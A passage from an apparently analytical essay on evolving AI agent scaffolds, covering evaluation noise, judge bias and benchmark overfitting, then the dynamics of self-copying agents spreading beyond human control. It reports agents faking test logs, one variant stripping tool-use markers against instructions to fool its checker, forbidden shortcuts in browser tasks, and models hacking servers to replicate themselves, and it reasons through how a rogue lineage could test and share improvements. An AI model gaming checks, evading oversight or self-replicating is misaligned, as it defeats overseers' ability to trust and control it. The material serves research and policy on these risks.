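Other evidence is less favourable to aimed edits. *Towards Direct Evaluation of Harness Optimizers via Priority Ranking* (2026) examined 150 scaffolds from real searches and classed 45% to 48% of the updates as harmful. Most of the mistakes outside the prompts remained at the end. One customer-service agent had instructions to skip the greeting and start by calling a text-matching tool, which it then called 14 times to no purpose. People verified these classifications, but they were not based on pass rates, so they don't show whether the average edit did harm.

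In the same study, three models judged whether specific updates they had made raised or lowered the pass rate. They were right 55%, 50% and 33% of the time, no better overall than guessing. A model may be able to aim an edit at a particular failure without being able to predict how the edit will affect everything else.

*Harness-R1* (2026) found a related weakness in strong models that edit scaffolds without rerunning them. Their edits looked reasonable, but the gains were unstable and sometimes negative. The researchers therefore trained an editor on the measured results of its edits. This training takes many task runs, but the trained editor may then need fewer in each later search.

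Testing the editor may also be cheaper than testing every edit. In the priority-ranking study, a model ranks the parts of a scaffold (prompt, tools, memory and workflow) by how much each would benefit from a change. The correct ranking comes from earlier task runs. Models' scores on this test correlated at 0.60 with how much they improved agents in full searches, and the test was at least 8 times cheaper and 17 times faster than those searches. It can help someone choose a good editor, but it can't predict whether that editor's next change will work.

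### Fewer, better-considered edits

A search can also spend more effort on each edit before testing it. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) compares two systems on the 26-circle problem also used to test EvoAlloc, where the score is the sum of the radii. OpenEvolve, an open imitation of AlphaEvolve, generates each new program with a single model call. Vesper, the paper's own system, uses a coding agent that can read the existing code, run its new program and fix errors before submitting it.

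Both systems used the same model and 40 million tokens.

| System | Programs | Tokens per program | Best score in two searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 1,510 | 26,500 | 2.541 |
| Vesper | 452 | 89,600 | 2.636 |

The best human score was 2.634. Vesper's tokens cost more, so Ishibashi and colleagues also ran OpenEvolve with enough tokens to match Vesper's cost of about $390, this time using the general version of the model. OpenEvolve generated 4,239 programs but reached only 2.502.

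This is good evidence that a careful program can be worth several hasty ones, but weaker evidence that a search can work with less testing. Vesper's agents could run the scoring program while they worked, so each submission may have been tested several times already. Those tests take almost no computation for circles, but an agent that tested each change to itself this way would need task runs. The systems also differ in other ways, and the study covers one problem with two searches per condition.

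Vesper's agents could also consult a database of earlier attempts, with notes. This gave no clear benefit and sometimes coincided with lower scores, perhaps because reading the database used tokens that could have gone toward more programs. Records seem to help when they show the cause of a failure, as in the *Meta-Harness* experiment, but a longer history isn't always worth the tokens it uses.

Letting a self-modifying agent think longer adds proportionally little time when tests are long. Doubling SIFT's writing time from 11 to 22 minutes would add only 7% to the total time for a variant that gets 50 task runs, but 55% for one that gets three. The groups that test most thoroughly therefore have the most reason to let their agents think longer.

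### What reading the code can miss

Some effects of an edit appear only when the model runs, as with Promptbreeder's "SOLUTION" prompt. Edits can also interfere with each other, so a judge that rates each one correctly could still overrate the combination. When Lin and colleagues added parts of their final scaffold to the starting one separately, the memory added 5.6 points, the tools 3.3 and the middleware (code that intervenes between the agent's steps) 2.2. These gains total 11.1 points, but the complete scaffold gained only 7.3. On the hardest tasks, adding only the memory gave 63.3%, compared with 53.3% for the complete scaffold. Several parts each made the agent recheck its work, which used up its limited time.

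Unlike the noise in task runs, a judge's bias doesn't average out over more comparisons. SIFT's judge tended to rank cautious changes higher, and on SWE-bench it placed one such variant above another that did better when retested. If the same judge guides a lineage for many generations, the agents may accumulate the traits it overrates.

Ren and colleagues saw a possible case when they replaced ELITE's combining step with a judge like SIFT's. The final agent passed 85.0% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks but only 46.0% of 50 Polyglot exercises, down from 64.0% for the starting agent. The judge's rankings did not reflect this drop of nine exercises, though the result comes from a single search.

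Weaker judges are least reliable when variants are close in quality. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5 ranked a whole archive about as well as GPT-5.4 did, with rank correlations of 0.71 and 0.72. But among the five variants it ranked highest, GPT-5 put only half of the pairs in the right order, the same as guessing, while GPT-5.4 ordered every pair in its own top five correctly. Each result comes from one search. A search could sensibly use a judge to discard the obviously poor variants and save task runs for the leaders.

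ELITE's results suggest that a weak agent needs almost no task runs to make its first large improvements, as long as something catches the broken variants. They don't establish how much testing the later, smaller improvements need. ELITE's task-run count also leaves out the runs made after the search, which showed that two of the five updates had lowered the score. Checking all five updates on 60 tasks each would take 300 runs. At the two tested searches' cost per run, that comes to $11 to $17, more than the $8 spent on the search itself. These runs would reveal a collapse like that of the variant that scored 3.3%, but confirming a 5-point change would take hundreds of pairs of runs for each update.

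## When the test measures the wrong thing

With enough task runs, a search can learn almost exactly how often a variant passes its test. The variant may still be no better at the work its users need. A measured score is the sum of three parts:

measured score = quality on the real objective + bias + noise.

Repeated runs average out noise but not bias, which is the gap between a variant's true pass rate on the test and its quality on the real objective. A bias that raised every score equally would be harmless, because the variants would keep their order. Bias becomes a problem when an edit raises it. For example, RSI-Bench's four-minute limit favours edits that help an agent beat the deadline and do nothing else, and repeating the test only makes their advantage more certain.

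A lineage can therefore go through many fast generations, each a real improvement on the test, and get no better at anything else.

### Evolved scaffolds and extra attempts

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, raised two objections to earlier studies of evolved scaffolds. Those studies reported scores on the same benchmark they had used for the search. They also did not account for the search's many attempts at every task, though an ordinary agent also solves more tasks when it gets several attempts at each.

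The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a version of the benchmark with 28 of its 89 tasks repaired. All methods started from the same minimal scaffold, whose only tool ran commands, and had five attempts at each task.

- In parallel sampling, the agent makes five separate attempts with the starting scaffold.
- In sequential refinement, it also keeps the starting scaffold, but reads a summary of its previous attempt before each new one.
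- In shared evolution, a model revises one scaffold for all the tasks after each round. This was the system that Lin and colleagues built, without a component that looks up scaffolds already tuned to the benchmark.
- In task-specific evolution, a model revises a separate scaffold for each task after each attempt.

In one experiment the methods had no access to the benchmark's checks, so the agent had to submit an answer without knowing whether it was right. In the other, the checks reported whether each attempt had passed. The table gives averages over the three models.

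| Method | Submitted answer passes, no checks | At least one of five attempts passes, with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Shared evolution | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Task-specific evolution | 71.8% | 85.6% |

A single attempt with the starting scaffold passed about 68% of the time. Shared evolution did no better than that without the checks. With the checks, its five attempts solved fewer tasks than five attempts with an unchanged scaffold.

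This comparison suits someone who wants those 89 tasks solved, but it is less fair to evolution if the goal is a better agent for later work. Parallel sampling needs five attempts at every future task and a way to pick the right answer, while an evolved scaffold needs one attempt. The best evolved scaffolds passed 69.7% of tasks on a single attempt, 2.1 points more than the starting scaffold in the same experiment.

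To test whether such gains carry over to new tasks, Wang and colleagues split the benchmark into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing among the evolved scaffolds, and 34 that the search never used. On those 34, the average pass rate was 63.2% both before and after evolution. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 did not change, and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. With two runs per task, the gain and the loss each amount to about one run in 68.

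The paper interprets this as a sign of severe overfitting, meaning that the scaffolds had adapted to the particular tasks in the search, but the evidence for that is weak. Evolution had gained only 2.1 points even on the tasks it had used, so there was little gain to lose on new ones. If two scaffolds get different results on a fifth of runs, the average change on the 34 tasks has a standard error of about 3 points, and a real gain of 5 points could have gone undetected. The choice of scaffold was based on 10 tasks, where a single pass rate has a standard error of about 15 points. The search was also small. Five rounds on 45 tasks come to only 225 task runs, about an eighth of the number in Lin and colleagues' own search. The experiment does show that a short search on this benchmark brings no large gain on new tasks.

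Wang and colleagues suggest that a better scaffold may have little room to improve scores on Terminal-Bench. Agents already pass most of the tasks with a command tool and a basic prompt, and the remaining failures may be due to the model. They therefore tried task-specific evolution on ARC-AGI-3, where each game has unfamiliar rules that the agent must work out. Across 25 games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed scaffold and 77.5 when it could revise its scaffold as it played, with the same number of moves. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2. On five longer games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, the gains were 6.4 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.9 for GPT-5.4.

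Each of those scaffolds was needed for only one game. Adapting to the test is a problem only when the real objective differs from the test.

### Which gains carry over

Other searches have produced gains that transferred to tasks they had not used. Zhang and colleagues took the best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench search and ran it unchanged on Polyglot. It passed 28.9% of the exercises, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent and 30.7% for the best agent from a search on Polyglot itself. The SWE-bench search thus achieved nearly nine-tenths of the Polyglot search's improvement without using any Polyglot exercises. Transfer was weaker in the other direction, where the Polyglot agent raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%. A third search used only Python exercises, and its best agent did about as well in other languages as the best agent from a search on all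 six languages.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine is also by Wang and colleagues, but a different team. About two-thirds of the gain from its long search carried over to related tasks that the search had never used. With a newer model, the same agent set a record of 27.0% on a benchmark of more recent bug reports. The agent is good, but there is no score for the starting agent on that benchmark, so we can't tell how much the search contributed.

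Ren and colleagues' comparison with ELITE, which evolves an agent without task runs, is less encouraging for both machines. Both machines used results on 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their searches. The researchers then tested all the final agents on those 60 tasks and on two benchmarks that no search had used. The table shows the change from the starting agent, in points.

| Model and search | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
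|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Darwin Gödel Machine | +26.7 | −0.7 | −1.3 |
| DeepSeek, Huxley-Gödel Machine | +28.3 | +1.3 | +0.7 |
| DeepSeek, ELITE | +25.6 | +9.3 | +5.3 |
| Qwen, Darwin Gödel Machine | +16.7 | +6.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen, Huxley-Gödel Machine | +15.0 | +6.0 | +8.0 |
| Qwen, ELITE | +12.3 | +8.7 | +11.3 |

The DeepSeek figures are averages of three searches, and every ELITE search beat all six non-ELITE searches on both unused benchmarks. The Qwen results for the two machines come from one search each.

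Overfitting is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the first column and the others. ELITE could not have adapted to tasks it never ran, yet with DeepSeek it too gained far more on SWE-bench Pro than elsewhere, probably because the starting agent's faults did more damage there. The difference between methods is better evidence of the harm from selecting on SWE-bench Pro. With DeepSeek, ELITE gained 9.3 points on SWE-bench Verified, while the searches that tested variants gained almost nothing.

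Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, used four existing methods to evolve scaffolds on 120 tasks from Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal work. The evolved scaffolds gained 1.3 to 3.6 points on those tasks and 1.6 to 2.3 points on 40 new tasks from the same benchmark, so most of the improvement carried over. Averaged over three other benchmarks of office work, the change ranged from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of about 1. These scaffolds seem to have adapted to the benchmark as a whole more than to its individual tasks. For instance, a language model grades the legal work, so a scaffold could gain by producing the kind of document that this particular grader scores highly, and testing on new tasks from the same benchmark would not reveal that.

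Distance therefore explains some of the disagreement between studies, and so does the kind of fault a search repairs. A tool that replaces one line instead of a whole file helps with almost any programming task, while advice about one benchmark's output format helps only on that benchmark. A crude starting agent has more faults of the general kind for a search to find.

The browser-agent result in *DarwinX* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) fits this account. The search used 300 artificial tasks graded by a language model, and the final test used 1,260 separate tasks with exact checks. The pass rate still rose from 43.5% to 93.0%. But the starting scaffold was originally for coding and handled browsers badly, and another scaffold with the same model already passed 86.1%.

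The Darwin Gödel Machine began with the same crude agent in 2025 and in the 2026 rerun, but its gains carried over to Polyglot only in 2025, so the crude starting agent can't be the whole explanation. The newer model may have coped better with the crude tools, leaving fewer general gains to find, though ELITE still found some.

The information that guides the edits probably matters as well. ELITE's editor reads only the agent's code, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's reads logs of failed tasks and may write repairs specific to those tasks. Zhou and colleagues describe experiments with agents' memories on six coding benchmarks, in which general routines for checking work transferred more reliably than records of specific runs. Some of those records were so specific that they did harm on other tasks. The *Meta-Harness* experiment found that failure records help an editor choose what to change,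 but they may also make its edits too narrow. The studies differ in all these respects at once, so none of them shows how much each one matters.

### Higher scores without better work

A variant can also raise its score by interfering with the measurement. The clearest case comes from a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given a very long text, it sometimes made up a tool call and its result. Sakana AI, which helped build the system, describes in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* an agent that made up a log of passing tests it had never run. The agent later read the log and concluded that its changes were sound.

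Zhang and colleagues set up a search for agent variants that would not fake tool use. The agent's software added markers to the record whenever it actually used a tool. A variant lost points if those markers appeared in the model's own text, because that meant the model was imitating a tool call. One variant scored 1.67 out of 2 with real repairs, such as deleting invented results from the output. Another scored 2.0 after only two edits. It had removed the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the checker could no longer detect the problem, although the model still faked tool use.

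A search that selects by score would pick the second variant, and repeating the test would only confirm its lead. The researchers caught the gaming by reading the stored history of code changes. They had already hidden the checking code from the agents, because agents gamed the test this way more often when they could see that code.

Selection doesn't always encourage such behaviour, since an agent that can do the task properly has less to gain from a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues audited the DarwinX browser agent's runs for forbidden shortcuts, such as accessing the testing system or directly altering an application's stored data. The starting agent passed 53.0% of tasks by the benchmark's checks, but only 43.5% once the auditors discounted runs that broke the rules. The evolved agent passed 94.4% before the audit and 93.0% after it, and rule-breaking runs fell from 293 to 17. The team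 points to new instructions that gave the agent a legitimate procedure to follow when it got stuck.

### The price of a better test

Each way of guarding against bias requires more evaluation. Setting tasks aside leaves fewer for the search, so its scores become noisier. Once results on the reserved tasks decide which variant survives, those tasks have become part of the search, and an unbiased check needs new ones. Testing whether a scaffold has adapted to a whole benchmark requires a second benchmark, where confirming a 5-point gain takes roughly another 620 pairs of runs.

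A search without such checks can look far more successful than it is. In another DarwinX search, on command-line tasks, the score on the screening tasks rose from 50.5% to 100%. On 41 reserved tasks, the final agent passed 28 and the starting agent passed 25. Four other high-scoring variants passed 24, 25, 26 and 27, so a variant could score well in the search and be no better than the starting agent.

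Hiding the scoring code takes few extra runs, but it withholds information that could help the agent diagnose its failures. Review takes more work when it covers the agent's actions as well as the code. In the browser audit, a program looked for suspicious actions, a second model examined the flagged runs, and people judged the rest, about 5% of the starting agent's runs. Human review can add a night or a weekend to the elapsed time unless the search continues during the review.

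Reading an edit takes much less compute than testing it. In Xia and colleagues' RRSI system, a model rejects any edit that mentions particular tasks or answers before the variant is run. RRSI also limits how many changes an edit may combine, allows for noise when comparing scores, and accepts a more expensive scaffold only if the gain justifies the expense.

With these rules, the search gained 1.1 points on its own legal tasks and 3.9 on the three other benchmarks, compared with 3.4 and 0.6 without them. Removing only the rules for proposing edits, or only those for accepting them, gave results in between, so the review alone doesn't explain the difference. The unrestricted search also produced a scaffold that used 57% more tokens per task, which makes every later test more expensive.

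### Progress on the real objective

Bias enters the breeder's equation as a second correlation. Let ρ be the correlation, across variants, between the true pass rate on the test and quality on the real objective. If m is the average effect of an edit, the real gain per generation is

m + i × r × ρ × σ.

More task runs can bring r close to 1, but they do not change ρ. The next table reuses the earlier example, in which the best scorer of ten replaces its parent and the average edit does 2 points of harm. Here that harm applies to both the test and the real objective. The values of ρ are illustrative.

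| Correlation ρ | Best number of runs per variant | Real gain per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 0.10 points |
| 0.75 | 43 | 0.05 points |
| 0.5 | 95 | 0.01 points |
| 0.25 | none | always a loss |

Halving the correlation slows real progress sevenfold, because selection has to offset the harmful edits before it can produce any net gain. At a correlation of 0.25, selection can't offset them, no matter how many runs each variant gets.

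Suppose a group doesn't know that ρ is 0.5 and keeps using 27 runs. Every 15 hours, the agent's true pass rate on the test rises by 1.6 points, while its real performance falls by 0.2 points. Nearly half the adopted changes still improve real performance, so the effective generation time lengthens only from about 24 hours to 32. Real performance falls because the other changes do slightly more harm in total than the helpful ones do good.

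Effective generation time also depends on which objective matters. In 43 hours, the DeepSeek rerun of the Darwin Gödel Machine improved greatly on SWE-bench Pro but did not visibly improve on Polyglot.

A better test can be worth using even when it takes much longer to run. In the example, raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.75 would make real progress nearly twice as fast, even if every task run took twice as long.

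## Selection among self-copying agents outside the laboratory

A laboratory search can run the same task as often as its budget allows. Wang and colleagues, for example, assume that the environment is reset to the same state before every test. An agent that spreads across other people's computers without permission has no repeatable test unless it sets one up. It still gets results of a kind, because some copies keep running, earn money and make further copies, while others don't. If the objective is to spread, these results are unbiased because they measure spreading directly. But they come slowly, and nobody can repeat them under the same conditions.

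### How well agents copy themselves

An agent can copy itself either by copying the whole model, which then runs on the new machine without outside help, or by copying only its scaffold and continuing to call a model that a company hosts. The essay *Personality self-replicators* discusses the second method, using the example of OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. The text files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another total about 50 kilobytes and take about a second to upload.

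Copying a model is much harder. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, trace the concern about self-replicating agents to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In 2024 METR described "rogue replication", in which agents acquire resources and resist shutdown, as a distinct threat. Air and colleagues told agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable test server, install a model and scaffold there, and start them. The Qwen models copied themselves, while the Claude and GPT models copied a Qwen model because they can't access their own parameters.

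| Model doing the copying | Attempts that produced a working copy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |

These figures leave out attempts in which the model refused. In another experiment, one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B led to a chain of three copies, each made by the one before, on rented machines in three countries. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy.

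The servers were easy targets because each had no defences and one simple weakness, which the agents knew where to find. Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable servers with suitable chips is probably the main obstacle to this kind of copying in the real world.

RepliBench, an evaluation from the UK government's AI Security Institute, separately tests the skills an agent needs to copy itself. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gave results for 11 of RepliBench's 20 sets of tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves on new machines and staying there. The tasks are simplified, and the institute considered models unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

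A lineage grows only if the average copy makes more than one working copy before it stops running. At a success rate of 19%, that takes more than five attempts per copy, and at 6% it takes about 17. Nobody has measured the rate against defended servers, where it would presumably be lower.

### Survival and income as scores

Suppose 40% of an agent's copies last a month, and a change to the scaffold would raise this to 45%. By the earlier formula for agents that work on separate tasks, detecting the difference reliably takes about 1,530 copies of each version. In a laboratory, giving both versions the same tasks more than halves the number of runs needed. Outside the laboratory, two copies rarely encounter the same customers, hosts and defences, so most of that reduction is lost.

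A lineage with 3,060 copies could finish the comparison in a month, but one with 20 copies would need nearly 13 years. By then, the conditions that made the change useful would probably be gone.

Income is a faster signal. If each of the 20 copies does ten jobs a day, and the change raises the share of jobs that customers pay for from 40% to 45%, the same comparison takes about 15 days. But real jobs differ in size and difficulty, so a few large payments could decide the result.

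The thought experiment *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* describes a lineage of agents that support themselves through paid jobs. One agent bids below the usual price, wins more work and passes the strategy on to its descendants. Another tries more complex jobs, fails and runs out of money. Researchers in a laboratory could test the second strategy on another 50 tasks before dropping it, but in this scenario the agent is gone, even if it ran out of money because of bad luck on two or three jobs.

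The number of copies an agent leaves is an even noisier signal. Suppose the average agent leaves one successor, the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, and the true averages of different variants have a standard deviation of 5%. The correlation between the number of successors and true quality is then about 0.05. One agent's whole lifetime therefore gives less information about its variant than a single three-minute task run, which had a selection accuracy of 0.10 in the earlier example.

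### Testing a change before adopting it

A self-copying agent could avoid some of this noise by testing its variants on practice tasks, as laboratory searches do, but the tests would use computing power that could have run more copies.

A 50-task test in SIFT cost $6. Air and colleagues put the price of renting a chip that can run one of the smaller Qwen models at $1 to $2 an hour, so $6 would keep another copy of the agent running for three to six hours. Confirming a 5-point gain with 620 pairs of runs would cost about $150 at SIFT's prices, enough to run that copy for three to six days.

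Whether testing is worth the lost growth depends on how long the benefit lasts. If a lineage gives up 10% of its growth for one week to find a change that makes it grow 5% faster, it recovers the loss after two weeks of faster growth. A large lineage can also divide the work of testing among more copies, since one test can serve a thousand copies as well as one. But a copy that adopts other copies' findings and never runs tests has more computing left for copying. Natural selection could therefore favour copies that don't test, unless the lineage somehow shares the work of testing.

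The choice of practice tasks brings back the problem of bias. A lineage could use a public coding benchmark, but nobody knows how well such scores predict survival. Short tests also miss rare events. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that people who breed AI systems deliberately may miss rare catastrophic failures because they can test only how a system behaves. A lineage that tests itself has the same problem. A fault that stops a copy about once a month would almost certainly not appear in 50 three-minute tasks, but it could ruin a lineage whose copies need to last for months.

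### Letting the copies compete

When agents copy themselves, the copies carry different changes, and those whose changes help them survive leave more copies. This natural selection happens during the copies' ordinary activity, so evaluating the changes takes no extra work, though the lineage loses the copies with bad changes.

Simple programs already evolve this way under controlled conditions. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* recounts that the computer viruses of the 1980s copied themselves but did not evolve. Those viruses inspired Tierra, a system in which copying introduced small changes and programs could gain an advantage only by copying faster. The programs became shorter, which saved copying time, and some began to run other programs' copying code instead of their own. So selection for spreading doesn't have to produce more capable programs. An agent lineage might likewise lose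 abilities that its original users valued if those abilities cost money and don't help it spread.

A good variant can die out by chance, an effect biologists call drift. The effect is strongest when the variant is rare. If only one copy carries a useful change and the machine running it shuts down, the change is lost. *Fixation probability of a beneficial mutation conferring decreased generation time* explains that once hundreds of copies carry the change, luck largely averages out and its further spread is predictable. In Avida, a later system of self-copying programs, each new program in a full population replaces a randomly chosen one. *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations* identifies this replacement as the source of drift in Avida.

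Let N be the number of agents and s the advantage of a variant, so that s = 5% means it leaves 5% more copies per generation than the others. A standard result, which *The look-ahead effect of phenotypic mutations* sets out, gives the probability that a single new variant eventually takes over the whole population:

u = (1 − e^(−2s))/(1 − e^(−2Ns)).

A variant that starts in one of N agents and has no advantage has a 1/N probability of spreading to the whole population, because each agent is equally likely to be the ancestor of all later ones.

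| Advantage s | Chance of takeover, 20 agents | Chance of takeover, 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| −5% | 1.6% | practically zero |
| none | 5.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.23% |
| 1% | 6.0% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 11% | 9.5% |

A 1% improvement is hardly more likely than a change with no effect to take over a population of 20 agents, but it is 20 times as likely to take over a population of 1,000. Selection reliably favors an improvement only if its advantage, s, is large relative to 1/N, where N is the number of agents. Even among 1,000 agents, a 5% improvement disappears about nine times in ten, so it would have to arise about ten times, on average, to succeed once. Some harmful changes also spread through small populations by chance, much as some pass a short benchmark test.

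A variant that escapes early loss still needs time to spread. Each generation multiplies the ratio of its copies to all others by about 1 + s. For takeover, that ratio has to rise from 1 to 999 up to 999 to 1, or roughly N²-fold, which takes about

2 ln(N)/s = 2 × 6.9/0.05 ≈ 280 generations.

*Interference of Competing Beneficial Mutations on Recombining Chromosomes* similarly measures takeover time from when a variant's share is 1/N until it is nearly 1. The true time is somewhat shorter, because the variants that survive tend to have multiplied quickly at first.

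How long this takes on the clock depends on how quickly new copies replace old ones.

| Average time before a new copy replaces an old one | Time for 280 generations |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 12 days |
| 1 day | 9 months |
| 1 week | 5 years |
| 1 month | 23 years |

Air and colleagues' agents took about an hour to make a copy. But a population of steady size turns over that fast only if its members also disappear within an hour or so. If copies usually last a month, making each one in a second would hardly speed up turnover.

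A growing population can have short generations, but it may run out of room to grow before selection changes it much. If the number of agents doubled every hour, one agent would become about a thousand in ten hours. Over those ten generations, a variant with a 5% advantage would go from 1% of the copies to only about 1.6%.

A change takes 280 generations to reach every agent, but takeovers can overlap, so the gap between one improvement and the next may be shorter. When takeovers overlap, the descendants of agents with different useful changes compete, and one change usually drives out the other. In animals and plants, sexual reproduction can combine both changes. According to *Personality self-replicators*, agents could split and combine freely because they are made of text files. A merged scaffold may not work, so ELITE checks its combined edits before adopting them.

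### Sharing results and borrowing scaffolds

Agents can share the work of testing as well as their files. If 100 copies divide the 1,240 task runs needed to confirm a 5-point gain, they can finish in about 37 minutes instead of 62 hours, for the same money. They can then send the finding to every copy as an update. A change that would need 280 generations to spread by descent could reach a thousand agents in minutes, without first having to survive the early stage when drift is most likely to eliminate it.

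Pooling experience has helped in the laboratory. *The View from Nowhere* (2026) describes a search that chooses one parent but uses successes, failures and past edits from the whole population to decide how to improve it. The search produced stronger agents with less spending on model calls. Its population shared an archive and a set of tasks, which a scattered lineage would have to arrange for itself.

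When copies change independently, a bad edit eliminates only one of them. But if they share updates, a variant wrongly judged to be an improvement lowers the performance of the whole lineage at once, and a broken update could end the lineage.

A lineage could also adopt improvements that people have already tested. The OpenClaw code had 51,000 public copies, or forks, when *Personality self-replicators* appeared. Its users run it on real work every day, and developers repair what fails. An agent can benefit from that testing just by installing a new release. The rate of improvement then depends mostly on human programmers, whose changes suit their users and may not help an agent survive.

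A lineage that could switch to a better model would probably gain far more from doing so than from natural selection among its scaffolds, at least while models improve as quickly as they did in Air and colleagues' tests. With an identical set-up, the success rate in those tests rose from 6% with Claude Opus 4 to 81% with Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later. A 5% improvement would also need about nine months to take over a population of 1,000 agents that each last a day.

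### Has selection begun?

Experiments so far show that agents can copy themselves when they are prompted to or given a reason to. It is less clear whether they would do so unprompted. Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) reports tests at Fudan University in which 11 of 32 models copied themselves after prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed". Müller and colleagues cite the same study as evidence of self-replication "without explicit prompting". The two accounts may be compatible, since a prompt like this one doesn't mention copying. The UK AI Security Institute, however, found no evidence of spontaneous attempts.

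Copying alone is also not evolution. Air and colleagues' agents passed on the same instructions at every step. Their copies differed in details such as start-up scripts, but the experiment did not measure whether any difference was inherited or affected later success. The small models in *Self-Replicating Language Models* had heritable variation, but only in a laboratory experiment.

Reports from outside the laboratory are harder to interpret. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, describes a malicious agent that recruits other agents to mine cryptocurrency. Recruiting spreads the operation, but selection would require recruits to inherit changes that affect how far they themselves spread. Lacsina, in *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*, reports that thousands of agents used an obscure German wiki as a message board. This suggests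 that agents can share information without a system built for it, though no copying was involved. Anthropic has tested small models on cheap Android TV boxes and warned that such models could soon spread across household devices. Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) notes that the work does not demonstrate a fully autonomous worm in the wild.

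None of these cases shows natural selection among agents. Showing it would require tracking inherited differences over several generations and finding that some variants consistently left more copies. Estimates of takeover times outside the laboratory are therefore inferred from population genetics, using assumed values for N, s and generation length.

Researchers disagree about how soon AI systems could evolve without people controlling selection. Müller and colleagues distinguish "breeder" settings, where people choose which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" settings, where selection happens without them. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, accepts the distinction but calls today's methods domesticated evolution, because people set the benchmarks and control reproduction. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) also assumes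 that, at least at first, people will decide which lineages get computing power. Müller and colleagues concede that the self-copying seen so far is "not yet a consequence of evolution", but argue that it makes the move to an ecosystem possible and that regulators shouldn't wait for that move before acting.

On present evidence, Boudry is right about the current situation, but that doesn't settle how much warning there would be. The scaffold files are small and easy to edit, so variation and inheritance would take almost no extra effort once agents could pay for their own computing and stay running. Müller and colleagues' case is strongest here, because *Personality self-replicators* argues that such a population would be easier to stop before it had spread far.

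In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want regulators to have a measurable way to tell when a deployed system has become able to evolve. Regulators could sensibly start by measuring how many copies are running without an owner, how long they last, and whether they pass on their edits. Population size matters especially, because with only 20 agents, most small improvements would be only slightly more likely to spread than useless changes.
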